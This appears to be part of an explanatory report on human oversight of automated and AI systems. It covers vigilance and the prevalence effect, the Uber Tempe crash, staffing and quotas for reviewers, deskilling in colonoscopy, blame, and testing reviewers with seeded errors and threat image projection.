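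In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts. Suppose one of Mackworth's watchers had a d′ of 4 throughout but became stricter about what to report, so that detection fell from 84% to 72%. False alarms would also fall, but only from two or three in the first half-hour to one or none in the last. A researcher could easily miss so small a change and conclude from the fall in detection that the watcher had become worse at telling the jumps apart. Other researchers replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

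McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used a method that depends less on counting false alarms. Their 356 participants watched pairs of small marks appear 40 times a minute and reported any pair further apart than a set distance. The gap between the marks varied, so the researchers could measure how detection rose as the gap widened. People who have become stricter need a wider gap before they respond, while people whose minds have wandered miss even the widest gaps. The researchers found both changes. They also found decisive evidence against a loss of discriminability, even though they had chosen a fast, difficult task to encourage one.

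This counts against the idea that people run out of a mental resource. It also means that making defects easier to see will help an inspector who has become too strict about what counts as a defect, but not one who has stopped looking.

The vigilance decrement is probably a bigger problem for someone monitoring a running process than for someone working through a queue of boards. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in classic vigilance experiments vanish quickly, while a radiologist's or baggage screener's image stays on the screen until they move on. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays.

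### When targets are rare

People working through a queue have a different problem, called the prevalence effect. They can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been searching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

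An ideal observer who weighed misses and false alarms equally, and missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, would miss about half of them at 1% prevalence. The people in the experiment therefore changed less than this ideal observer would. A high miss rate for rare targets doesn't by itself show that somebody is careless.

People also stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when targets were rare, and answered sooner that there was no target. A lower cutoff won't help people find targets among the objects they skipped.

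Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offered a more reassuring explanation, that someone who has pressed "no target" a hundred times in a row may press it again before registering what is on the screen. When participants could correct their last answer, they corrected many of their misses, and most of the prevalence effect disappeared.

Wolfe's group replied with harder images in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009). People searching simulated baggage could again correct their answers, but they still missed many rare targets. Both sides seem to be right about their own tasks. Slips of the hand explain many misses when the target is obvious once seen, but not when it is hidden in clutter. Review software should have a button that reopens the last case, because it is easy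 to add, but it won't prevent all the misses.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons had usable data. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, where much real screening takes place.

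The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one. Factory inspectors and baggage screeners rarely get such feedback, so the shift may be smaller among them.

### Evidence from airports and hospitals

The prevalence effect does occur in professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening queue over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms as a set, so that half showed cancer, they missed 12%. (AI that sorts mammograms changes prevalence too, since the radiologist may see mostly suspicious ones.)

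In another 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags as part of the screeners' final evaluation. These screeners, too, missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare.

Figures from working checkpoints are harder to interpret. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners at a European airport found 88% of the artificial threats that the X-ray machines added to images of real bags as a test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners, but that figure comes from undercover tests at US airports in 2015 that also covered body searches. Neither figure shows how much rarity matters, because the tests didn't compare rare threats with common ones.

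There is little field evidence for the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counted 608 papers on the subject in a medical database but only four earlier studies of people at work. One study of radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but gave few details of its methods. Another, with 16 operators, found no decline.

The 2024 study is much larger, covering 360 readers and mammograms from more than a million women. Over a session, the readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. This supports Broadbent's view about images that stay on the screen. But the readers were experts who could work at their own pace, so the result is not a good reason to expect the same from control room operators.

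### A lone operator in a test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

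The woman was an exception because Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, its engineers had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The alert to the operator sounded only after that second, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

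The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, and looked up from the last glance about one second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

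The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor supervision. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, so the remaining operator had to record unusual events as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless somebody reported a problem.

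One crash can't show how monitoring affects people in general, and the operator chose to put on a television show, which is different from a lapse of attention. But other operators broke the rules too. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators violating its phone policy, even with so few checks.

The case also differs from Mackworth's experiments in that the operator set the phone down before the drive began, and the crash came after only 39 minutes on public roads. Uber required a break after four and a half hours of driving. After the crash, Uber cut this to two hours and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, but neither limit would have applied to this drive. It was more relevant that Uber also brought back the second person and installed a camera system that chimes and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

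### Which remedies help

There is good laboratory evidence for breaks and shorter watches. Mackworth's half-hour break is one example. Another is a 1958 experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The field evidence is weaker, since the radar studies had conflicting results and the mammogram readers showed no decline to prevent. One of the four earlier field studies compared baggage screeners on their usual 20-minute sessions with others who could work for up to an hour and take a break when they chose. That design can't separate the effect of longer sessions from that of choosing when to stop.

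Limiting each stretch of live monitoring to about half an hour is a reasonable precaution. Rotating people between jobs is one way to do this, although the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments on breaks. Rotation also means more handovers, and Bainbridge's plant operators needed time to get a feel for the process before they could control it well. When people check images at their own pace, breaks may be worth having for comfort, but they probably won't raise the catch rate much.

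In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people slow down. The only one that helped was a short burst of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. When targets became rare again, people remained more willing to report them, but they also raised more false alarms. A burst that works this way will always increase false alarms, so it makes sense only where misses are more serious than false alarms.

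Some evidence from people who do the job also supports using bursts. The 125 new airport screeners did three rounds with rare threats, one with common threats and feedback, and a final one with rare threats. They did better in the final round than in the first three. Every screener had the burst, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The test also doesn't show whether the effect would last through a shift.

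Periodic feedback may also help with long watches. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), discriminability fell by 0.40 standard deviations over an 18-minute task for people who got such feedback and by 1.09 for those who didn't. This is compatible with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every image made people stricter about rare targets, because an occasional summary can keep people interested without constantly reminding them that there is nothing to find. Rewarding people more for finding rare targets also helps, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

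A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. Suppose two inspectors each find 44% of the defective boards and wrongly reject 1.6% of the good ones, as in the second row of the table. The factory pulls any board that either inspector rejects. If their errors are independent, they find 69 of the 100 defective boards and reject about 310 good ones. A single inspector who found 69 just by rejecting boards on weaker evidence would reject about 650 good ones. The benefit is smaller if both inspectors tend to miss the same defects.

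Working together may remove this advantage. Having pairs search the same images together failed as a remedy in the 2007 experiments, and having a partner made no difference in Skitka's flight simulations. Hospitals do use two separate readers for mammograms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known targets added to the queue did not find more cancers than double screening. The NTSB considered Uber's removal of its second operator a loss of protection, but it had no trial comparing one operator with two.

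Having people periodically do a task by hand instead of only watching it is promising for monitoring jobs. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. After 40 minutes, some people took over the engine task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. This evidence comes only from the laboratory, and some processes are not safe to hand back to a person for practice. Where it is safe, regular manual work would also maintain the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

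## Setting up the overseer's job: authority, time and skill

Managers, not reviewers, decide on breaks, second readers and practice sessions. They also decide how many cases each reviewer gets, what the reviewer learns about the system and whether the reviewer can stop it. Poor decisions can keep even a careful reviewer with a well-designed screen from catching errors.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues call oversight effective when the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

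Causal power means that the overseer can change what happens. Overseers lack it when the stop button is broken, when the organisation ignores overrides by default, or when the chance to override lasts a split second. An inspector who spots a bad board after the truck carrying it has left also lacks causal power over that board.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to act, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each available action would do. This knowledge needn't be perfect, but a reviewer may lack it if they have only a few seconds per case or never heard that the factory had changed its chip supplier.

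Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or tedium can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind will wander. Replacing that person with someone else won't help much.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks the job exists to reduce. A racist overseer who deliberately marks down applicants of colour fails this condition, but a conflict of roles is probably a more common problem. Suppose a hiring manager has to both watch for unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. Correcting an unfair ranking may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper, which counts against the manager in the second role.

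Meeting only some of the conditions for effective oversight can be dangerous. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators could override the automatic safety system but had no direct reading of a crucial water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

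The definition is nearly circular as a prediction, since someone who knows about a risk, can stop it and wants to stop it usually will. It is more useful for working out why a particular arrangement fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, pairs similar conditions with things an organisation can measure. These include how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help, how their typical review time compares with the time available, and how long a practice shutdown takes.

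An organisation that measures none of this may have what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight". This means there is a named reviewer and a record of approvals, but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to find and stop a problem.

### Who watches what

One person can rarely meet the conditions for catching every kind of error, because some errors are visible in a single case and others only across thousands. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose a framework that divides the work among several roles. Its task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. Its oversight layer contains the people, tools and rules that monitor the task layer and intervene in it.

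The framework divides oversight further. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For the hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on head CT scans, the roles work out roughly like this:

| Layer | Who | What they see | What they can do |
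|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Radiologists, emergency clinicians | The scan, the AI's output, the patient's history | Diagnose, report and treat |
| Real-time oversight | The radiologist reporting the scan | An output that doesn't fit the scan or the patient | Override or ignore it, get a second opinion, report the error |
| Systemic oversight | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Alert and override rates, clusters of errors, changes after updates | Restrict or suspend the AI, retrain it, change procedures |
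| Compliance oversight | Compliance officers, regulators | Audits, incident reports, use outside the approved purpose | Order changes, restrict use, withdraw certification |

One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who uses AI to read a scan also does real-time oversight when rejecting its output.

The radiologist is well placed to notice that the AI has mistaken a harmless calcification for bleeding. But if the AI misses bleeding slightly more often in one group of patients, each miss looks like an ordinary mistake, and no radiologist sees enough of them to find the pattern.

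In the factory example, such a signal can be faint. Suppose the system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The reviewer of flagged boards now finds 80 real defects among 575 flags per batch, instead of 90 among 585. Nobody would notice the change from one real defect in every 6.5 flags to one in every 7.2, and in a single batch it could easily be chance. Over ten batches, the count falls from about 900 to 800, which chance would rarely produce.

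Even then, the overseer can't tell from the flags alone whether the system has got worse or the factory has started making better boards. The passed boards would contain about nine defects per batch if the boards had improved and 20 if the system had deteriorated. To tell which has happened, the overseer needs the random samples of passed boards described earlier, combined over many batches.

Aggregate data have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a single strange case. The first cracked chip from a new supplier barely changes any average, but an inspector who sees it may realise at once that something is new.

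Design also partly determines what front-line staff can see. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when English isn't the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only a low score has no reason to doubt it. In their example, the manager also gets a warning when the audio is poor or the transcript has many errors, and can then ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.

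### Escalation and the power to stop

An inspector who sees the first cracked chip must be able to tell someone who can act on it. The factory should name that person, say how quickly they must answer and decide what happens to the boards in the meantime. Adding more overseers doesn't guarantee action. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in the hiring example, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

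In the hospital example, the radiologist can reject the AI's output for one patient, but only a clinical lead can suspend the AI for a whole type of finding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents that act on their own, gives reviewers more power. They can stop an agent, revoke its access to tools, pause a workflow and reverse actions that haven't taken full effect.

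Whether any worker or only the overseer should be able to stop an automated system depends on how fast harm spreads and how much damage an unnecessary stop does. A factory could compromise by letting any inspector hold a batch for an hour while the overseer decides whether to take the system out of service, since an hour's delay costs little compared with a recall. In an emergency department, switching off a tool that puts urgent scans first could itself delay treatment, so the hospital needs a substitute procedure before it gives anyone the authority to switch the tool off.

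The factory also needs a substitute for the system when the inspector stops it. Without the system, carefully checking all 10,000 boards takes about 167 hours. If the factory can neither find those hours nor postpone its deliveries, the inspector has formal authority to stop the system but little practical ability to do so. A drill would reveal this problem, which is a good reason to follow *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and time practice shutdowns to check that they finish before the harm would occur.

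### How many reviewers

Suppose the factory makes one batch of 10,000 boards a day, and each reviewer can check boards for six hours of an eight-hour shift. The other two hours go to breaks, handovers and reporting problems.

| Daily work | Time per board | Hours of checking | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 585 flagged boards | 60 seconds | 9.75 | 2 |
| 585 flagged boards and 1,000 passed boards | 60 seconds | 26.4 | 5 |
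| All 10,000 boards | 5 seconds | 13.9 | 3 |
| All 10,000 boards | 60 seconds | 166.7 | 28 |

The 1,000 passed boards are the 500 with the highest scores and 500 chosen at random from the rest, as suggested earlier. Checking them for misses more than doubles the staff needed, which may be why organisations are tempted to skip it.

Whether it is more thorough to have three people glance at every board or two people check 6% of them depends on the defect. The Siemens workers in the heatmap experiment did well at about five seconds per image, with a picture of a faultless board beside each one. Five seconds may be enough to spot a missing part, but probably not a hairline crack, and certainly not a conflict between two income records in a benefit claim. The factory should measure how long a competent reviewer needs and calculate the staff from that, instead of dividing the existing staff's hours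 by the number of boards.

Two reviewers have 12 hours between them for 9.75 hours of work a day. If the system's specificity falls from 95% to 90%, it flags 1,080 boards a day, which take 18 hours to check. The reviewers must then let the queue grow or cut their time per board from a minute to 40 seconds. A fault in the system can therefore make them rush when the factory most needs their review.

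*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds this limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The warning signs of overload include older cases in the queue, more approvals per hour and less time spent on each case.

Overload also affects how people feel about the job. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade too generously. They also wanted clearly stated responsibilities and the chance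 to compare notes with other reviewers. The workshops explored what the job was like, so they are weak evidence about which approach catches the most errors.

### Quotas and penalties

A quota can undo a sensible staffing plan. Suppose the factory requires its reviewers to clear 100 flagged boards an hour. That allows 36 seconds per board, but a proper check takes 60. A reviewer can meet the quota by checking 56 boards properly and giving the other 44 five seconds each. If the reviewer lets the machine's flag stand on those 44, the factory scraps about 37 good boards every hour while recording that the reviewer met the quota. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets like this, which reward people for quickly accepting the AI's output.

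Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let an output stand even when they think it is wrong. A reviewer who judges every flagged board at the factory correctly overrides the machine 495 times a day. If each override required a five-minute report, one day's reports would take 41 hours, more than four times as long as the checking.

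Blame can also discourage reviewers from overriding the machine when they should. If a wrongful override and an accepted machine error harm the factory equally, a reviewer should override the machine whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But suppose managers blame reviewers three times as severely for a wrongful override. A reviewer who wants to minimise blame should then override only when at least 75% sure that the machine is wrong. A reviewer who is 70% sure will accept the machine's decision, even though overriding it would probably be right.

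Organisations need some record of overrides, since many are mistakes. A fairer method is to ask for a brief reason on a random sample of decisions, split equally between agreements and overrides, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing. Managers should also avoid rewarding overrides for their own sake. Sterz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system to feel needed.

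Override rates can help show when a review has become a formality, if the overseer knows what rate to expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That is clearly true for flagged boards, where a good reviewer should override about 85% of the flags, but less certain for passed boards, where a conscientious inspector might work for two days without finding anything.

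### Does using AI erode skill?

A reviewer who has enough time and faces no penalty for disagreeing still needs the skill to do the task. Bainbridge expected automation to erode that skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

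Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

It is much less certain that AI caused the fall, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The analysis adjusted for differences in the patients' age and sex, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear how patients ended up in the second group. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Sánchez adds that seasonal changes or a longer trend could be responsible.

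Workload is another possible explanation. The study counted 795 eligible examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, some with AI and some without. If the doctors were busier, they may have been more hurried, and the analysis did not adjust for workload.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

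| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, with a range of 11% to 47%. The ranges overlap, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

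The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and these doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

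In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń's team wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

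An organisation can find out fairly cheaply whether its reviewers are losing their skills, and it shouldn't assume the answer either way.

### Practice without the machine

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people make a share of real decisions themselves. Neither source shows that working without automation preserves skill, but the simulator experiment in which people briefly took back the engine task makes it plausible.

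Simply turning the machine off would give the factory's inspectors little practice. In an hour, an inspector could check 60 unsorted boards, which would contain 0.6 defects on average. A practice set should contain many more, say 20 defective boards out of 60, with their true status known. (The inspector's score on such a set will probably be better than it would be at work, where defects are rare.)

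The practice set should include the machine's mistakes, which for the factory means boards like the ten misses in its error profile. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at finding them later. Inspectors who practised only on the 90 defects that the machine caught would learn to find what it already finds.

This training covers only failures that somebody has already discovered. The factory has to add new ones to the practice set as it finds them in samples of passed boards, and inspectors still need enough general skill to recognise a fault that isn't in the set.

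### Who gets the blame

When a system fails despite all this, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but they were working with misleading instruments, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started it. Newspapers still reported that human error was mainly responsible.

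Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At one point the plane was tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

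The Uber crash in Tempe also partly fits this pattern. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the operator. The NTSB later blamed both Uber and the operator.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of seeing the fault and the story reached the public only after months of investigation. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appeared to be in control. These are a few famous cases, so we can't tell from them how often blame is misplaced.

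The idea also doesn't excuse everyone who was at the controls, because a person can deserve some of the blame and still receive too much of it. The Uber operator, for example, had been streaming a television show.

The conditions for effective oversight can help divide responsibility for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible to the extent that they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Several people can meet these conditions at once, so holding a reviewer responsible doesn't absolve the manager.

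Suppose the factory's machine passes a board with a cracked chip, and the chip causes a fire. The reviewer, who sees only flagged boards, is not responsible. The manager who decided that nobody would check passed boards is responsible, and so is anyone who changed the supplier without telling the overseer. If the machine had flagged the board and a reviewer had cleared it after 40 seconds because the queue was too long, the reviewer would share responsibility with the manager who set the staffing. If the reviewer had plenty of time and cleared the board without looking, the reviewer would bear most of the responsibility.

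Reviewers seem to notice when they have no real control. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a system without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about a drone crash, and had less of a role in causing it, than people who did have a choice. Requiring a signature from someone who can't change the outcome may therefore do little to make them careful.

Dividing responsibility fairly also depends on records that organisations often don't keep. The decision log shows who approved the board, but to judge that person fairly, an investigator also needs to know how long the queue was, what the screen showed, what training the reviewer had received, whether anyone had answered earlier warnings, and who set the quota.

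## Testing whether the review catches errors

The easiest figure to take from a decision log is the override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change. A low rate can mean that the machine is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. These three reviews of 1,000 cases all have an override rate of 2%:

| Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Total overrides | Errors left |
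|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The reviewer in the top row removes every error, while the one in the middle row lets 80% of them through. In the bottom row, the review doubles the number of errors.

An agreement rate has the same weakness because it is 100% minus the override rate. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The AI may have been right about 96% of the time, or the clinicians may have accepted some bad recommendations.

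### What to measure

Two measures would distinguish the three reviews: the catch rate (the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects) and the wrongful override rate (the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones). Both require cases whose true status is known. The overseer should calculate the catch rate separately for misses and false alarms, because a combined figure can hide a low catch rate for misses.

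Suppose the factory's reviewers correct 480 of the 495 false alarms and wrongly clear nine of the 90 real defects. Their catch rate is 97% for false alarms and zero for misses, and their wrongful override rate on flagged boards is 10%. To find out whether this is any good, the factory has to compare the reviewers and machine together with each working alone. Suppose an unaided inspector would miss five defects and scrap 99 good boards. Scrapping a good board costs $20 and each check costs $1:

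| | Defects missed | Good boards scrapped | Total cost if a miss costs $200 | Total cost if a miss costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 495 | $11,900 | $29,900 |
| Machine and reviewers | 19 | 15 | $4,685 | $38,885 |
| Inspector alone | 5 | 99 | $12,980 | $21,980 |

The factory has to decide what the review's errors cost before it can judge the review, because the same review is by far the cheapest arrangement when a miss costs $200 and the most expensive when a miss costs $2,000.

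A fair comparison requires similar cases in all three arrangements. The overseer could randomly split a set of boards whose status is known, then have inspectors check one half with the machine's answers and the other half without them.

Time per case is a useful warning, but a person can look at a board for a full minute and still miss the crack. The average can also hide a mix of proper checks and five-second glances, like those of the reviewer working to a quota, so the overseer should look at how the times vary.

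### Seeded errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows where all the machine's errors are, so nobody can calculate what share the reviewer catches. The overseer can get around this problem with seeded errors, which are cases with known errors placed in the queue to test whether the reviewer finds them.

The overseer first has to choose realistic errors, ideally ones the machine has made. A seeded error is a defective board marked as passed if the reviewer checks passed boards, or a good board marked as flagged if the reviewer checks flagged ones. The set should cover the kinds of error in the machine's error profile, including difficult ones such as cracked chips. It should also include some cases where the machine is right, because otherwise a reviewer who overruled everything would get a perfect score.

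Next, the overseer hides the seeded cases among the real ones. The seeded cases need the same image quality, labels and time stamps as the others, and shouldn't arrive on a predictable schedule. Reviewers can know that tests take place without knowing which cases are tests.

The overseer should also avoid adding too many test cases. The 1,000 passed boards that the factory checks each day contain about six real defects, so adding five more would nearly double the number. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the test would overstate how well the reviewers normally do. Adding five cases to the 585 flagged boards would make little difference.

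Seeded cases must leave the process before they can do harm, whatever the reviewer decides. A factory can put a hidden tag on each seeded board and remove the board before packing. A hospital has to keep a seeded scan out of any real patient's record, and a benefits office has to stop a seeded claim from triggering a payment. The overseer should count the seeded cases when they go in and again when they come out, and hold the batch if one is missing. Using images of old boards avoids much of this risk because there is no physical board to lose.

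Finally, reviewers should get feedback. After a reviewer records a decision, the screen can reveal that the case was a test and show where the defect was. People can become less willing to report rare targets when they are constantly told that there was nothing to find, but feedback on seeded defects reminds them that targets do exist.

Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 80%. With *n* seeded errors and a share *p* found, a standard 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

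(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

Here the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. A colleague who finds 45 of 50 may not be any better, since chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 seeded errors, or ten weeks at five per working day. Even that interval would account only for chance, so the true catch rate could be well below it if the seeded errors are easier to catch than the machine's real ones.

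### Threat image projection

Threat image projection at airports is probably the longest-running use of seeded errors. Software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. The threat exists only on the screen, so nobody has to retrieve a test item afterwards. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was not yet using the method in 2003 but planned to.

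Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. The TSA also sends officers for more training if they miss a monthly target. Such targets are fair only if each screener is tested on enough images. Suppose the target is 80% and a screener sees 20 projected threats each month. A screener who finds 85% of projected threats in the long run will still fall below the target about one month in six by chance.

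The projected threats are also not always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images from their own airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had picked the images, the ratings implied that 34% were unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a placement no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Threats projected onto loose items in a tray were unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with only 8% for those projected into bags.

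The screeners at that airport found 88% of projected threats overall. If they found every unrealistic one, they found only about 82% of the rest. The researchers conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

Such a programme needs regular upkeep. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of airports sent the TSA no projection results in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, the TSA had turned the feature off for long periods because of software problems with new X-ray machines. The TSA also told the auditors that it might remove images that nearly everyone found and use harder ones instead. This keeps the test demanding, but a fall in the average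 score could then be due to harder images rather than worse screening.

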